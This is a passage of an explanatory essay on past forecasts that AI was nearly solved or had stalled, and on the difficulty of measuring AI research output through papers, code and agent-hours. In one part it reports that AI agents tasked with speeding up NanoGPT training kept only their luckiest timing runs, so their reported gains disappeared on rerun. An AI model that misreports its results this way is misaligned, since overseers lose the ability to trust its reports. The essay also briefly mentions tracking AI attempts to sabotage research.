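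Michelson was wrong to think that exceptions would not overturn the fundamental laws. His error was smaller than it sounds, because physicists kept the old laws for the conditions in which they had tested them. *The Physicists' Philosophy of Physics* (2024) describes this as normal in physics, where a broader theory shows that a well-tested one is only a good approximation. Students still learn Maxwell's electromagnetism and nineteenth-century thermodynamics, and engineers still use both.

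## Predictions that AI was nearly solved or had reached its limit

People have also predicted that AI was nearly solved or could go no further. The most famous of these predictions is genuine, unlike the remark credited to Kelvin. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote that within a generation few "compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines, and that "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved".

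Muehlhauser (2016) found the sentence on page 2 of Minsky's textbook while checking early AI forecasts against their original sources for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Minsky (1967) was more guarded in the preface to the book, *Computation*. He explained that nobody could yet write a systematic account of what computers can and can't do, because computers were unlike anything science had studied and the methods were changing too fast for anyone to extrapolate from the results so far. But he saw "no reason to suppose machines have any limitations not shared by man". That is a reason to think human-level AI is possible, but not to expect it by any particular date. The book's theory covers what a machine could compute in principle, not how long people would need to work out the program.

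A generation from 1967 ends somewhere in the 1990s. By then companies had made money from expert systems, programs that apply rules supplied by specialists. One of them was saving the computer maker DEC an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. But no machine came close to matching people across most kinds of thinking, as Minsky acknowledged. In May 1993 he told a visiting journalist that AI had faltered because researchers had "physics envy", a wish to reduce the mind to simple formulas, and that he didn't currently consider the laboratory he had founded a serious research institution (Horgan, 2026, *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*). Ten years later he was harsher, calling AI "brain-dead since the 1970s" (The Kurzweil Library, 2003, *AI Founder Blasts Modern Research*). It was convenient for Minsky to blame his colleagues when his own forecast had failed, though he may have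 been partly right.

A year after the book, Minsky sounded much more cautious. His group had just demonstrated a camera and mechanical arm that could stack blocks without step-by-step instructions. Technology Review's *Real-World Machines* (July/August 1968) quotes him as saying he didn't like to predict how far AI could go "using just the current stock of ideas and programming techniques". He said a problem sometimes looked insurmountable until somebody had a simple new idea or rearranged some old ones.

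The two statements conflict less than they seem to. In 1967 he predicted what people would achieve with a generation's worth of new ideas, and in 1968 he declined to say how far the existing ideas would go. His forecast therefore depended on people finding new ideas in time, and he had no way to estimate whether they would.

### Simon's ten-year forecasts

Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, had made more specific predictions in a 1957 talk written with Allen Newell. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints all four. Within ten years, he said, a computer would be the world chess champion (unless the rules barred it), a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, computers would write music that critics took seriously, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or "qualitative statements".

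Simon based these forecasts on programs that already existed. He, Newell and J. C. Shaw had written one that searched for proofs of theorems. Other programs designed small electric motors, composed music or played checkers fairly well. He admitted that there were still very few such programs.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Computer is chess champion (Simon and Newell) | 1967 | IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
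| Computer proves an important new theorem (Simon and Newell) | 1967 | A program proved the Robbins conjecture in 1996 |
| Chess programs play at master level (Mikhail Botvinnik) | 1975 | International master level in the late 1980s |
| Chess programs beat "experienced amateur" level (a bet by John McCarthy) | 1978 | McCarthy lost £250 |
| AI "substantially solved" (Minsky) | 1990s | Not solved |

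The Robbins conjecture held that three simple equations are enough to define the algebra of true and false. *The Advent of Technological Singularity* (2019) calls it an important open problem, so its proof would satisfy Simon's wording, though 29 years after his deadline. Whether his forecast about music came true depends on which critics you ask. His forecast about psychology is so loosely worded that a great many theories would already have met it.

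Like AI researchers, the former world chess champion Botvinnik expected quick progress. *Lessons from Chess* (2026) cites his forecast as an example of how much more slowly computer chess advanced than people had predicted.

Simon never accepted that he had been wrong. In September 1998 the computer scientist William Rapaport emailed him to ask where he had published the chess prediction. In their exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the four forecasts "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. The chess forecast was right about direction, since Deep Blue had won the year before, but the win took forty years instead of the ten he had predicted.

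The forecast that a computer would win at chess came true, but without the general intelligence that people had expected to come with it. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, early AI researchers believed that whoever got to the essence of great chess would have reached the core of human intelligence. Deep Blue won mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions on specialised chips, and it couldn't do anything else. People who treat a benchmark score as a sign of broader ability risk making the same mistake.

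Simon made another famous prediction in 1960, writing that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate this prediction, because Simon went on to say that humans would keep their comparative advantage in jobs such as handling rough terrain or dealing with people face to face. That caveat softens the forecast about employment more than the technical claim, since people can keep a comparative advantage in work that machines are able to do.

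### The Life magazine quotation

The boldest forecast attributed to Minsky appears in *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a Life magazine article about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. According to the article, he promised a machine with the general intelligence of an average human "in from three to eight years". It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and within months of reaching genius level its powers would be "incalculable". Other researchers supposedly thought this was a little optimistic and asked for 15 years.

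Minsky denied saying it. Muehlhauser cites two histories of AI that report Minsky's written protest at the time, and a later interview in which Minsky called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, said the article contained many imaginary quotations and described things the reporter had never seen. The article also misspells the robot's name, calls Alan Turing "Ronald", and says that Shakey, suitably equipped, could explore the moon alone for months, although the real robot could barely navigate a straight corridor.

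Minsky later said that he had agreed with McCarthy, who thought an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. The earliest source Muehlhauser could find for that view is from 1981, so it may not be what Minsky thought in 1970. Minsky's written rebuttal has not been found. Still, the reporter was so careless that the article's quotations are poor evidence of anyone's exact words, and this one shouldn't count as a failed forecast by Minsky. His colleagues' estimate of "15 years" is unreliable for the same reason.

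### How common the optimism was

Muehlhauser puts the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, and several other prominent people shared in the hype. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, or between about 1972 and 1989. By 1970 he expected a machine that far surpassed any human in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 15 years later than his earlier central estimate of 1979.

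Most early publications on AI gave no forecast, and Muehlhauser suspects that doubters had less reason to write one. At a 1961 panel discussion, Minsky said he would bet that the IBM 704, a computer millions of times slower than a 2015 smartphone, could read printed letters faster than a person if somebody programmed it properly. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

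Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said at the same event that tasks such as recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer, in which no single part had a simple job and groups of parts worked together. He warned that such a machine might be very hard to design. Today's neural networks, which are built from many simple connected units, fit his description quite well, although they run on ordinary digital chips. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

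The best evidence on typical opinion is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Asked when computers would show adult human intelligence, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years and 42% said in more than 50 years. The last group was right, since nobody had built such a system by 2022. The survey came late in the boom, so people might have answered more hopefully in 1967. Even so, it suggests that Minsky and Simon were among the optimists in a divided field.

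### Lighthill and the limits of 1960s methods

Other people predicted that AI had little further to go. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote a report for the research institute RAND called "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", which AI researchers mostly ignored or misrepresented. Muehlhauser expected to be unimpressed by it but concluded that its criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. However, Dreyfus tended to write that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed in the style of the day, which made the limits of those methods sound like the limits of the whole field.

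The most consequential verdict came from James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge. Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more requests for AI funding, and its chairman wanted an outsider's opinion. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers. *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1972) divided the field into three parts. He approved of advanced automation and of computer models of the brain, though both had achieved less than people had hoped. He was much more doubtful about "building robots", his name for the work meant to connect the other two, and without that link he saw no reason to treat AI as a single subject. He wrote that discoveries in no part of the field had "produced the major impact that was then promised".

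Part of his explanation was the combinatorial explosion, the way possibilities multiply with each step of a problem. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, so considering one move by each side means looking at about 1,200 sequences (35²), and considering three moves by each side means looking at about 1.8 billion (35⁶). Programs that worked on toy problems could therefore fail completely on slightly larger ones.

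McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI project, replied that researchers had known about this from the beginning and that much of their work consisted of finding shortcuts around it. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, his review of the report, he also complained that Lighthill had overlooked the field's main aim, the study of problem solving in its own right, whether in people or machines. He conceded that some researchers had been over-optimistic about general-purpose shortcuts. Others, he said, had thought they had found a scheme that could represent any problem, and had published dates that would have been reasonable if they had been right about it. He judged AI "only moderately successful" so far, with progress faster than in most social sciences and slower than in many physical ones.

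Lighthill was right that progress in speech recognition and machine translation was very disappointing at the time. Both are now everyday products, and a single kind of neural network handles translation, speech, images and computer code, so the field is more unified than he could see. His report was mostly a judgement on the past, but funders treated it as a forecast. According to a textbook Muehlhauser quotes, the British government used it as the basis for ending support for AI at all but two universities. Funding in Britain did not recover until the 1980s.

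In America, too, an advisory committee reported in 1966 that machine translation of general scientific text was not "in immediate prospect", and the government cancelled all its funding for translation projects. Three years later Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book proving that simple neural networks could not perform certain tasks. The proofs are correct but don't apply to the larger, many-layered networks that researchers use now. Even so, funding for neural network research nearly disappeared. Historians disagree about how severe the general downturn was, and one of them, Nils Nilsson, calls 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". But where funders did cut budgets, the claim that a line of research was finished helped slow it by reducing the effort put into it.

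### Walls from 2022 to 2025

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay in the magazine Nautilus called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He wrote that deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, might already be approaching diminishing returns. Laboratories expected larger models to keep improving because earlier ones had, but Marcus argued that this was only an observed trend, like Moore's law, and could stop. The trend also concerned how well models predicted text, which he didn't regard as understanding. Larger models were still unreliable on truthfulness and common sense. He recommended combining neural networks with the older approach of manipulating symbols by explicit rules.

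GPT-4 appeared a year later and did far better than GPT-3 on almost every test. The title was wrong as a forecast about the next few years. Marcus was right that making models larger would not stop them from confidently stating falsehoods, which they still do. Later systems also improved a lot by running code and checking their work with conventional software, which is somewhat similar to the combination he wanted. But these systems still rely mainly on neural networks, which are much larger than the ones he thought were nearing their limit.

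In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's forthcoming model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. One reason was a shortage of new high-quality text. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. In a talk that December he said that pretraining as people knew it would end, because there was only one internet to learn from.

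These reports seem to have been accurate about Orion, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It was a modest advance for its size. Overall progress had sped up by then, and the first reasoning models were already out, but many readers concluded that AI had stalled. The plateau ended in 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining loss fell sharply. Sutskever's claim was narrower than the headlines, because he expected researchers to find something else to scale, and reinforcement learning was one such thing.

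By October 2025 the mood was pessimistic again. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known programmer and former OpenAI researcher, called AI agents "slop" and thought they would need another decade to work properly. Two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, and compared the new agents to a powerful alien tool. Wiblin (2026) describes this reversal in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* He had planned a video on why people expected to wait longer for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, but opinion changed just as he was finishing the research.

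The pessimists had said that agents first needed a fundamental advance, such as the ability to keep learning on the job. As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody made one. Laboratories used more data and computing power, and models made fewer mistakes at each step, until it became quicker to give an agent a well-defined task than to do it yourself. He concludes that people kept predicting that progress would stall, but "it simply never did."

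That describes the overall trend fairly, but the doubts had some basis. Wiblin reports that agents still struggle to run a shop or deal with staff and suppliers. He also cites a rule of thumb from METR about tasks at the edge of a model's ability, where it succeeds half the time on average. The model always completes about a third of these tasks, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest, so extra attempts help with only some of the failures.

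Another complaint in 2025 was that language models had made no discoveries despite being trained on nearly everything written. In March, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued that laboratories were building models that resembled obedient students, able to answer hard questions but never going to ask new ones. In October, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found solutions that other people had already published.

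Taken literally, the complaint was already out of date. In May 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose and revise programs, found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard shortcut. A sceptic could credit much of that result to the search program and automatic checker, but this became harder to argue in 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. *Lessons from Chess*, from November 2026, notes that mathematicians disagree about AI's role but agree that nobody had expected such advances a year earlier. Wolf's worry about whether AI can ask new questions is harder to test, because someone else had posed the conjecture that the model disproved.

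### What a run of failed predictions can prove

Lists of failed predictions about AI have not been compiled fairly, but people often argue from them. Some conclude that today's optimists are wrong because earlier experts wrongly said AI was nearly solved, and others that AI has not reached its limit because earlier sceptics wrongly said it had.

For example, Prospect's *Artificial intelligence tragedies* (2008) used a shortened version of Minsky's sentence to sum up decades of failure. Hardly anyone quotes Shannon's caution or the 42% in the 1972 survey, because sensible forecasts that turned out right are less interesting to repeat. More systematic collections have problems too. In one collection of 65 forecasts of human-level AI, Muehlhauser found that about 70% came from three groups, including a close-knit circle of futurists and the people one blogger had interviewed. Only five were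 made by the field's founders before 1971.

Predictions that a field's main work is finished are even easier to forget when they come true. Prince Charles Island in the Canadian Arctic is about the size of Cyprus, yet published maps didn't show it until after an air crew spotted it in 1948. A geographer who said in 1950 that no more islands of that size remained to be discovered would have been correct, and nobody would remember it. Surveyors still measure how coasts erode and shift, but they have finished the main job of finding out where the land is. Checkers is a small example from AI. Researchers had worked on the game since the 1950s, and in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta settled the main question about it by proving that it ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly.

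A complete record of failed predictions would be decent evidence against a claim that a field will be finished next year, but weak evidence about the next few decades. Suppose somebody announces every year that a field will be finished within twelve months, and is wrong 49 times in a row. Those 49 failures would look the same whether the field finished in its fiftieth year or never did. If we start by treating every possible yearly chance of finishing as equally likely, the failures lower the chance for the next year to 1 in 51, or about 2%. But the chance of finishing within the next twenty years is still 20 in 70, or about 29%. This calculation assumes that the chance stays the same from year to year, which is doubtful in a field whose methods and budgets change so quickly.

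The same reasoning applies to forecasts of success. In 1996 Simon's chess prediction was 29 years overdue, but anyone who cited that record against Deep Blue would have been proved wrong the following May. The record is a better reason to doubt confident predictions about dates. Simon expected success thirty years too early, and Karpathy, by his own later account, expected it most of a decade too late.

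An argument about the subject itself is a better guide than a tally of earlier predictions. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (Dean and Naibo, 2024) quotes G. H. Hardy's worry from the 1920s that a mechanical method for solving every mathematical problem would bring mathematicians' work to an end. Hardy was confident that no such method existed, and in 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved him right. Geographers had a guide nearly as good, because their maps showed which coasts were still blank. Machine learning has no such map of the ideas that remain. The best reasons anyone has given for expecting a limit, such as Minsky and Papert's proofs or the shortage of text, have each applied to one method, and researchers got further by changing the method.

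## Why research output is harder to measure than research effort

Nobody can list the ideas that remain to be discovered, so people judge the pace of machine learning by what they can count, such as papers, lines of code and the hours that AI agents work. These counts used to track research at least loosely, because a paper or a program took somebody weeks of skilled work. AI now produces both with much less human work, so a count can triple in a year without anyone knowing how much more the field has learned.

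### Papers

The number of combinatorics papers per month doubled in six months, from 377 in January 2026 to 743. January was typical, as METR gives a monthly average of 368 for 2025. Twice as many papers could contain twice as many discoveries, or the same number of discoveries and several hundred minor exercises.

Conference submissions have surged too. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 meetings. In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and perhaps many more without new rules. They limited each author to five papers and required a video explaining each one, but the public list of submissions still reached 1,665. Submissions grew faster in machine learning, where ICLR, one of the main conferences, received 12,000 for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027.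 That fivefold rise in two years is probably much larger than the rise in the field's research output.

The STOC organisers see some value in the extra papers. They say that AI helps people solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the area or why anyone cares. The computer scientist Uriel Feige writes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (2026) that papers produced almost entirely by AI, and as good as those at major conferences, are becoming more common. A correct proof is a result even if its authors can't explain it. But it adds less to knowledge until somebody understands it well enough to see what follows, and a count of papers doesn't measure that difference.

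Other papers may contain no results at all. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 ICLR submissions and 10 preprints with blanks where results should be, or with notes saying that the reported numbers are hypothetical. One note describes the values as "simulated placeholder results" that the authors should replace. Shah points out that such notes don't prove that anyone meant to deceive, or that AI was involved. Twenty papers out of 60,000 is a tiny share, but Shah could find only those whose authors had forgotten to delete the note.

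Attempts to limit submissions will make preprint counts even harder to interpret. Jones (2026) reports in *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?* that arXiv, the largest preprint server, recently capped how many papers one person may submit. If the number of preprints levels off in 2027, the cap could be the reason.

Universities had trouble with paper counts long before this. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, repeats an old joke that "Deans can't read but they can count", and says young researchers learned to divide their work into the smallest pieces a conference would accept. A group of theorists now proposes that hiring committees consider at most three of the works a candidate produces from July 2026 onwards, and test how well the candidate understands them. They set no limit on earlier work, presumably because they think committees can still learn something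 about a researcher from a long list of papers written before that date.

### Inside the papers

The number of papers in arXiv's AI category more than quadrupled in the years leading up to June 2026, while most other categories grew only a little faster than before. James Brand's analysis from that month found no clear increase in the number of figures, tables or theorems per paper in a sample of about 70,000 full papers. Established authors were putting their names on more papers each year, but their output was roughly flat when Brand divided the credit for each paper among its co-authors.

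Brand also used a language model to turn 380,000 titles and abstracts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then compared each abstract with the 25 most similar ones from the previous month. Abstracts had been growing more alike for years, but those on language processing suddenly became much more alike when ChatGPT appeared. Brand thinks this happened because researchers moved into studying large language models, not because they used the models to write. This crowding makes duplicated work more likely, and λ in the equations above accounts for that duplication.

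The total number of results can grow even if the number per paper stays flat, because four times as many papers, each with as many tables as before, contain four times as many tables in total. Brand's figures are evidence against the idea that AI was helping researchers put more into each paper, but they don't measure whether the extra tables contained anything new. He also had GPT-5.4 rate theorems for novelty and importance, and its ratings showed no improvement, though he doesn't trust AI judges on that question.

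He trusts GPT-5.4 agents more when they look for errors. They checked 4,800 proofs and found that mistakes had, if anything, become more common in 2025, including algebra slips that a model could easily have caught. Many authors were apparently not yet using AI to check their work. The abstracts and proofs in the analysis end in 2025, so it doesn't cover the surge of papers in 2026.

In economics, the use of AI grew more than the number of papers did. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions*, estimates that between 25% and 50% of working papers contained AI writing by the summer of 2026. The number of working papers had grown substantially but unevenly by then, and submissions to journals and conferences had grown less. Paper counts are therefore a poor measure even of how much researchers use AI.

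### Code and agents

AI companies measure output by counting code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that a typical engineer's daily output was eight times what it was in 2024. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's shared projects. Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

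Some of the new code does jobs that Anthropic would never have paid a person to do. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But Anthropic had chosen not to spend four years of anyone's time on those errors, so the fixes were probably worth less to it than four years of an engineer's ordinary work.

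AI also increases the amount of code written more than the number of products finished. Brand cites a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, in which AI raised the number of lines of code written more than tenfold but had a far smaller effect on the number of software releases. METR's *Notes* summarise a test in which project maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent-written changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic checks. At Anthropic, people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, so review has become a bottleneck.

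OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, however much it gets done. The figure is therefore only a rough measure of effort, because an agent may finish a person's daily work in minutes or spend eight hours on a dead end. In the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

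OpenAI found that its researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since it began tracking this in January 2025. Its computing power had also grown a lot over that period, so agents can't account for the whole increase. The company calls such figures easy to gather but hard to interpret. As agents take over the easier tasks, researchers spend more time on the tasks that agents can't do, and those tasks increasingly determine how fast research moves.

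### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the researcher

Thomas Kwa's argument, mentioned at the start, tries to work out what Anthropic's eightfold increase in code means for research. Kwa (2026) uses the same kind of formula that Douglas and Verstyuk applied to computing power and researchers:

research = code^β × (other work)^(1−β)

Other work includes thinking, writing and discussing results, and β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets β at one half, about the median of the values people told him were reasonable. He assumes that AI doesn't help with the other work. Doubling the amount of code then raises research by 41%, and an eightfold increase, which is three doublings, multiplies it by 2.83.

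That formula fixes how easily code can replace other work, so Kwa tried a more general one that lets this vary through a number, σ. When σ is zero, code and other work are each useless without the other. As σ rises, one can replace the other more easily. For each value of σ, he calculated how much faster coding must have become for researchers to produce eight times as much code, assuming they divide their time in the way that most helps research.

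| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Gain per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75-fold |
| 1 (the simple formula) | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83-fold |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91-fold |
| 3 | 4.2-fold | 95% | 3.07-fold |

The gain hardly depends on how easily code can replace other work, because two effects offset each other. If code is of little use without other work, researchers shift time away from coding. Producing eight times as much code then requires an enormous speed-up in coding, which frees many hours for other work. If code easily replaces other work, researchers code almost all day, so a modest speed-up is enough to produce eight times as much.

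The two effects nearly cancel by luck. When σ is near 1, the correction to the simple formula is proportional to (ln M)²/2 − ln M, where M is the increase in code. The correction is zero when M is e², or about 7.4, which is close to eight.

Kwa can also rule out the case where σ is zero. Even if coding took no time, researchers would have only twice as many hours for other work and need only twice as much code. Finally, he supposes that AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code, which lowers the gain to between 2.3- and 2.7-fold.

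The result depends much more on β and on the eightfold figure. In the simple formula, the gain falls below twofold if researchers spent less than a third of their time coding before AI. The argument also assumes that a line of code written now is as useful as one written before AI. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If the true figure is 1.8, Anthropic's engineers are producing 4.4 times as much useful code instead of eight times, and Kwa's estimate drops to about twofold. Researchers may also write code because coding with AI is fun, which would violate the assumption that they divide their time sensibly.

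Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, takes these problems more seriously. He suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as long as necessary, and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave roughly 2.5 times as much useful code, and the simple formula would give a gain of only 1.6-fold. Kwa still considers about 2.5-fold a reasonable central estimate of the gain. AI probably helps with other work too, and if it made that work 1.3 times as productive, the simple estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

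The estimate of 2.83, if correct, means that AI is as useful as having every researcher work 2.83 times as fast. In the growth equations, that is an increase in effort. Research itself would speed up by less, because it also needs computing power. With weights that Kwa takes from Ryan Greenblatt, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing, research would be 1.77 times as fast if computing power stayed the same. That is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was still "well short of" doubling the pace of its progress.

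Surveys of researchers produce similar estimates, but people judge their own productivity badly. In a 2025 METR experiment, programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median answer was that the company's latest model let them produce four times as much. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses what that could mean. On one reading, the company would do equally well without AI if its technical staff worked four times as fast, which is a much stronger claim than anything Anthropic says about its overall progress.

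In a survey by METR (2026), respondents thought AI had doubled the value of their work, and METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects its staff were more cautious because they knew about earlier gaps between perceived and actual gains.

### What makes a result hard to count

Counting discoveries directly would avoid the problems with papers and code, but a few discoveries matter far more than the rest. The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, came from one paper at a 2017 conference that accepted several hundred others. Leaving it out would barely change a count of that year's papers. Anthropic argues that such breakthroughs come years apart and that most progress between them comes from small improvements. If so, it makes sense to add up the sizes of those improvements instead of counting them. For example, Google DeepMind reported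 in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had made one calculation in the training of its Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened the whole training run by only 1%.

The importance of a discovery may also take years to show. In 1991, researchers described mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network processes each input. Developers of large language models widely adopted the idea about thirty years later, so nobody counting results in 1992 could have weighted it correctly. METR notes that a laboratory may have to spend millions of dollars on computing to learn whether a new pretraining method works in a leading model. A count of recent discoveries will therefore miss some important ones, much as the survey of Nobel prizes may have undervalued the latest discoveries.

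Much of the best work is secret. Companies choose which improvements to announce, and they have the most reason to withhold methods that give them an advantage. Anthropic also limits how much the public version of its Claude Fable 5 model will help with developing leading language models. Outsiders may therefore discover less with AI than the company's own staff do.

Most science has no single score. A faster training method, a better benchmark and an explanation of why models make up facts are all useful, but there is no common unit for comparing them. Scientists usually judge each other's work by reading it. METR observes that when a field does have a numerical measure, it is generally because the answers are easy to check, so the measured part of research is not representative of the whole.

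### Gains that disappear in a fair test

Even where a score exists, a published improvement may not be real. A well-known example is metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together, such as photographs of the same bird species. For several years, papers in the field reported large advances, and some claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of decade-old methods.

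In 2020, Kevin Musgrave, Serge Belongie and Ser-Nam Lim checked claims of progress in metric learning in their paper *A Metric Learning Reality Check*. They found that many papers had tested the new method with a stronger network than the old method used, so part of the gain came from the network. Many had also used the test images to decide when to stop training or which settings to keep, which inflates any method's results. When Musgrave and his colleagues gave every method the same network and the same careful tuning, the newer ones were only slightly better than the old. An index of published records would therefore have shown years of rapid progress when the methods had barely improved.

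A similar check in 2025 tested optimisers, which matter more to today's laboratories. An optimiser is the rule a training program uses to adjust a model's weights, and the standard one for language models is AdamW. Researchers had proposed many replacements, often claiming that they trained a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Kaiyue Wen and colleagues thoroughly tuned ten optimisers, including AdamW, and compared them. The best were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 100 million weights, but only about 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion.

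These gains were real, unlike most of those in metric learning, but they were smaller than claimed and shrank as models grew. The leading laboratories train models far larger than any in the study, so an improvement measured on a small model may help little in those larger models, where it would matter most, and counting improvements doesn't account for this.

AI agents can also produce illusory gains. METR asked several models to speed up the training of NanoGPT, the small language model mentioned earlier. The logs of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 showed steady progress, but when METR reran the two models' final programs, neither was faster than the original. Training times vary by chance, and the agents had kept the luckiest measurements. If the times of identical runs typically differ from the average by 0.5%, the best of 100 runs will look more than 1% faster than average even if nothing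 has improved. Agents make it easy to run hundreds of experiments, so this kind of error should become more common unless researchers repeat their measurements.

### What people propose to measure instead

METR ran that test to try out a new measure, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement on a given problem. An agent would achieve more than a person on a smaller budget but less on a larger one.

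To calculate an agent's horizon, METR needs to know how much it costs people to make the same progress. Answers from two experienced NanoGPT contributors imply that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Suppose an agent finds a 1% improvement with its first $1,000 but has reached only 1.2% after $3,000. A person would achieve about 0.4% with $1,000 and 1.2% with $3,000, so the agent's horizon is $3,000, the budget at which the two match. METR estimated horizons between zero and $3,000 for the models it tested. The best of them, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made real improvements, though METR thinks the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of their changes.

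The advantage of this approach over counting agent-hours is that it adds up wages, the cost of running the model and the cost of experiments, and compares the total with a measured result. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and a count of agent-hours would leave them out. The test is also more realistic than one with easy gains left, because it starts from a program that people have already worked hard to improve.

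The horizon works only for problems with a numerical score and fairly steady progress. It doesn't cover people and agents working together, which is how most researchers use AI. If the estimated cost of human work is wrong, every model's horizon will be wrong, although METR expects the ranking of models to stay the same. Once agents are better value than people at every budget, there will be no horizon to measure. METR would then report how much improvement each dollar spent on agents buys.

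*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes 14 measures for AI companies, governments and independent groups to track. Many concern safety, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage research. Several would fill gaps in the evidence above.

| Proposed measure | What it would add | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed score each year | A direct measure of progress | Laboratories may have to train and test extra models |
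| Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | How much AI helps the people who use it | Skilled participants are expensive, and the results depend on the tasks |
| Software that logs how researchers spend their time | The share of time spent coding, which Kwa had to guess | Researchers' privacy |
| Defect rates in AI-generated code and analysis | A correction for quality in counts of code | Companies must record which work came from AI |
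| Computing's share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing staff | Chip prices and wages also affect it |

The time logs would be especially useful for Kwa's argument because they would show whether researchers now code more or less than before, which would narrow the estimates of σ as well as β. The defect rates would help settle Kwa's disagreement with Rush because they would show how much of the new code works, but they would not show whether the code was needed.

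Companies hold most of this information and may consider it commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of it in confidence and perhaps publish totals for the whole industry. Independent groups could use public sources to estimate staff numbers and how companies use computing power. Most of these figures would still measure effort, or how much of it AI supplies. Only the first measure in the table tracks progress directly, though a model may need less computing power because researchers found better training data rather than a better method.

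## How much of the gain comes from ideas and how much from compute and data

Laboratories rarely publish how much training compute they need to reach a fixed score, so outsiders have to estimate algorithmic efficiency by comparing models whose size, data and methods all differ. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes gains in this efficiency as better software shifting the whole curve that links compute to capability, whereas adding compute moves a laboratory up the existing curve.

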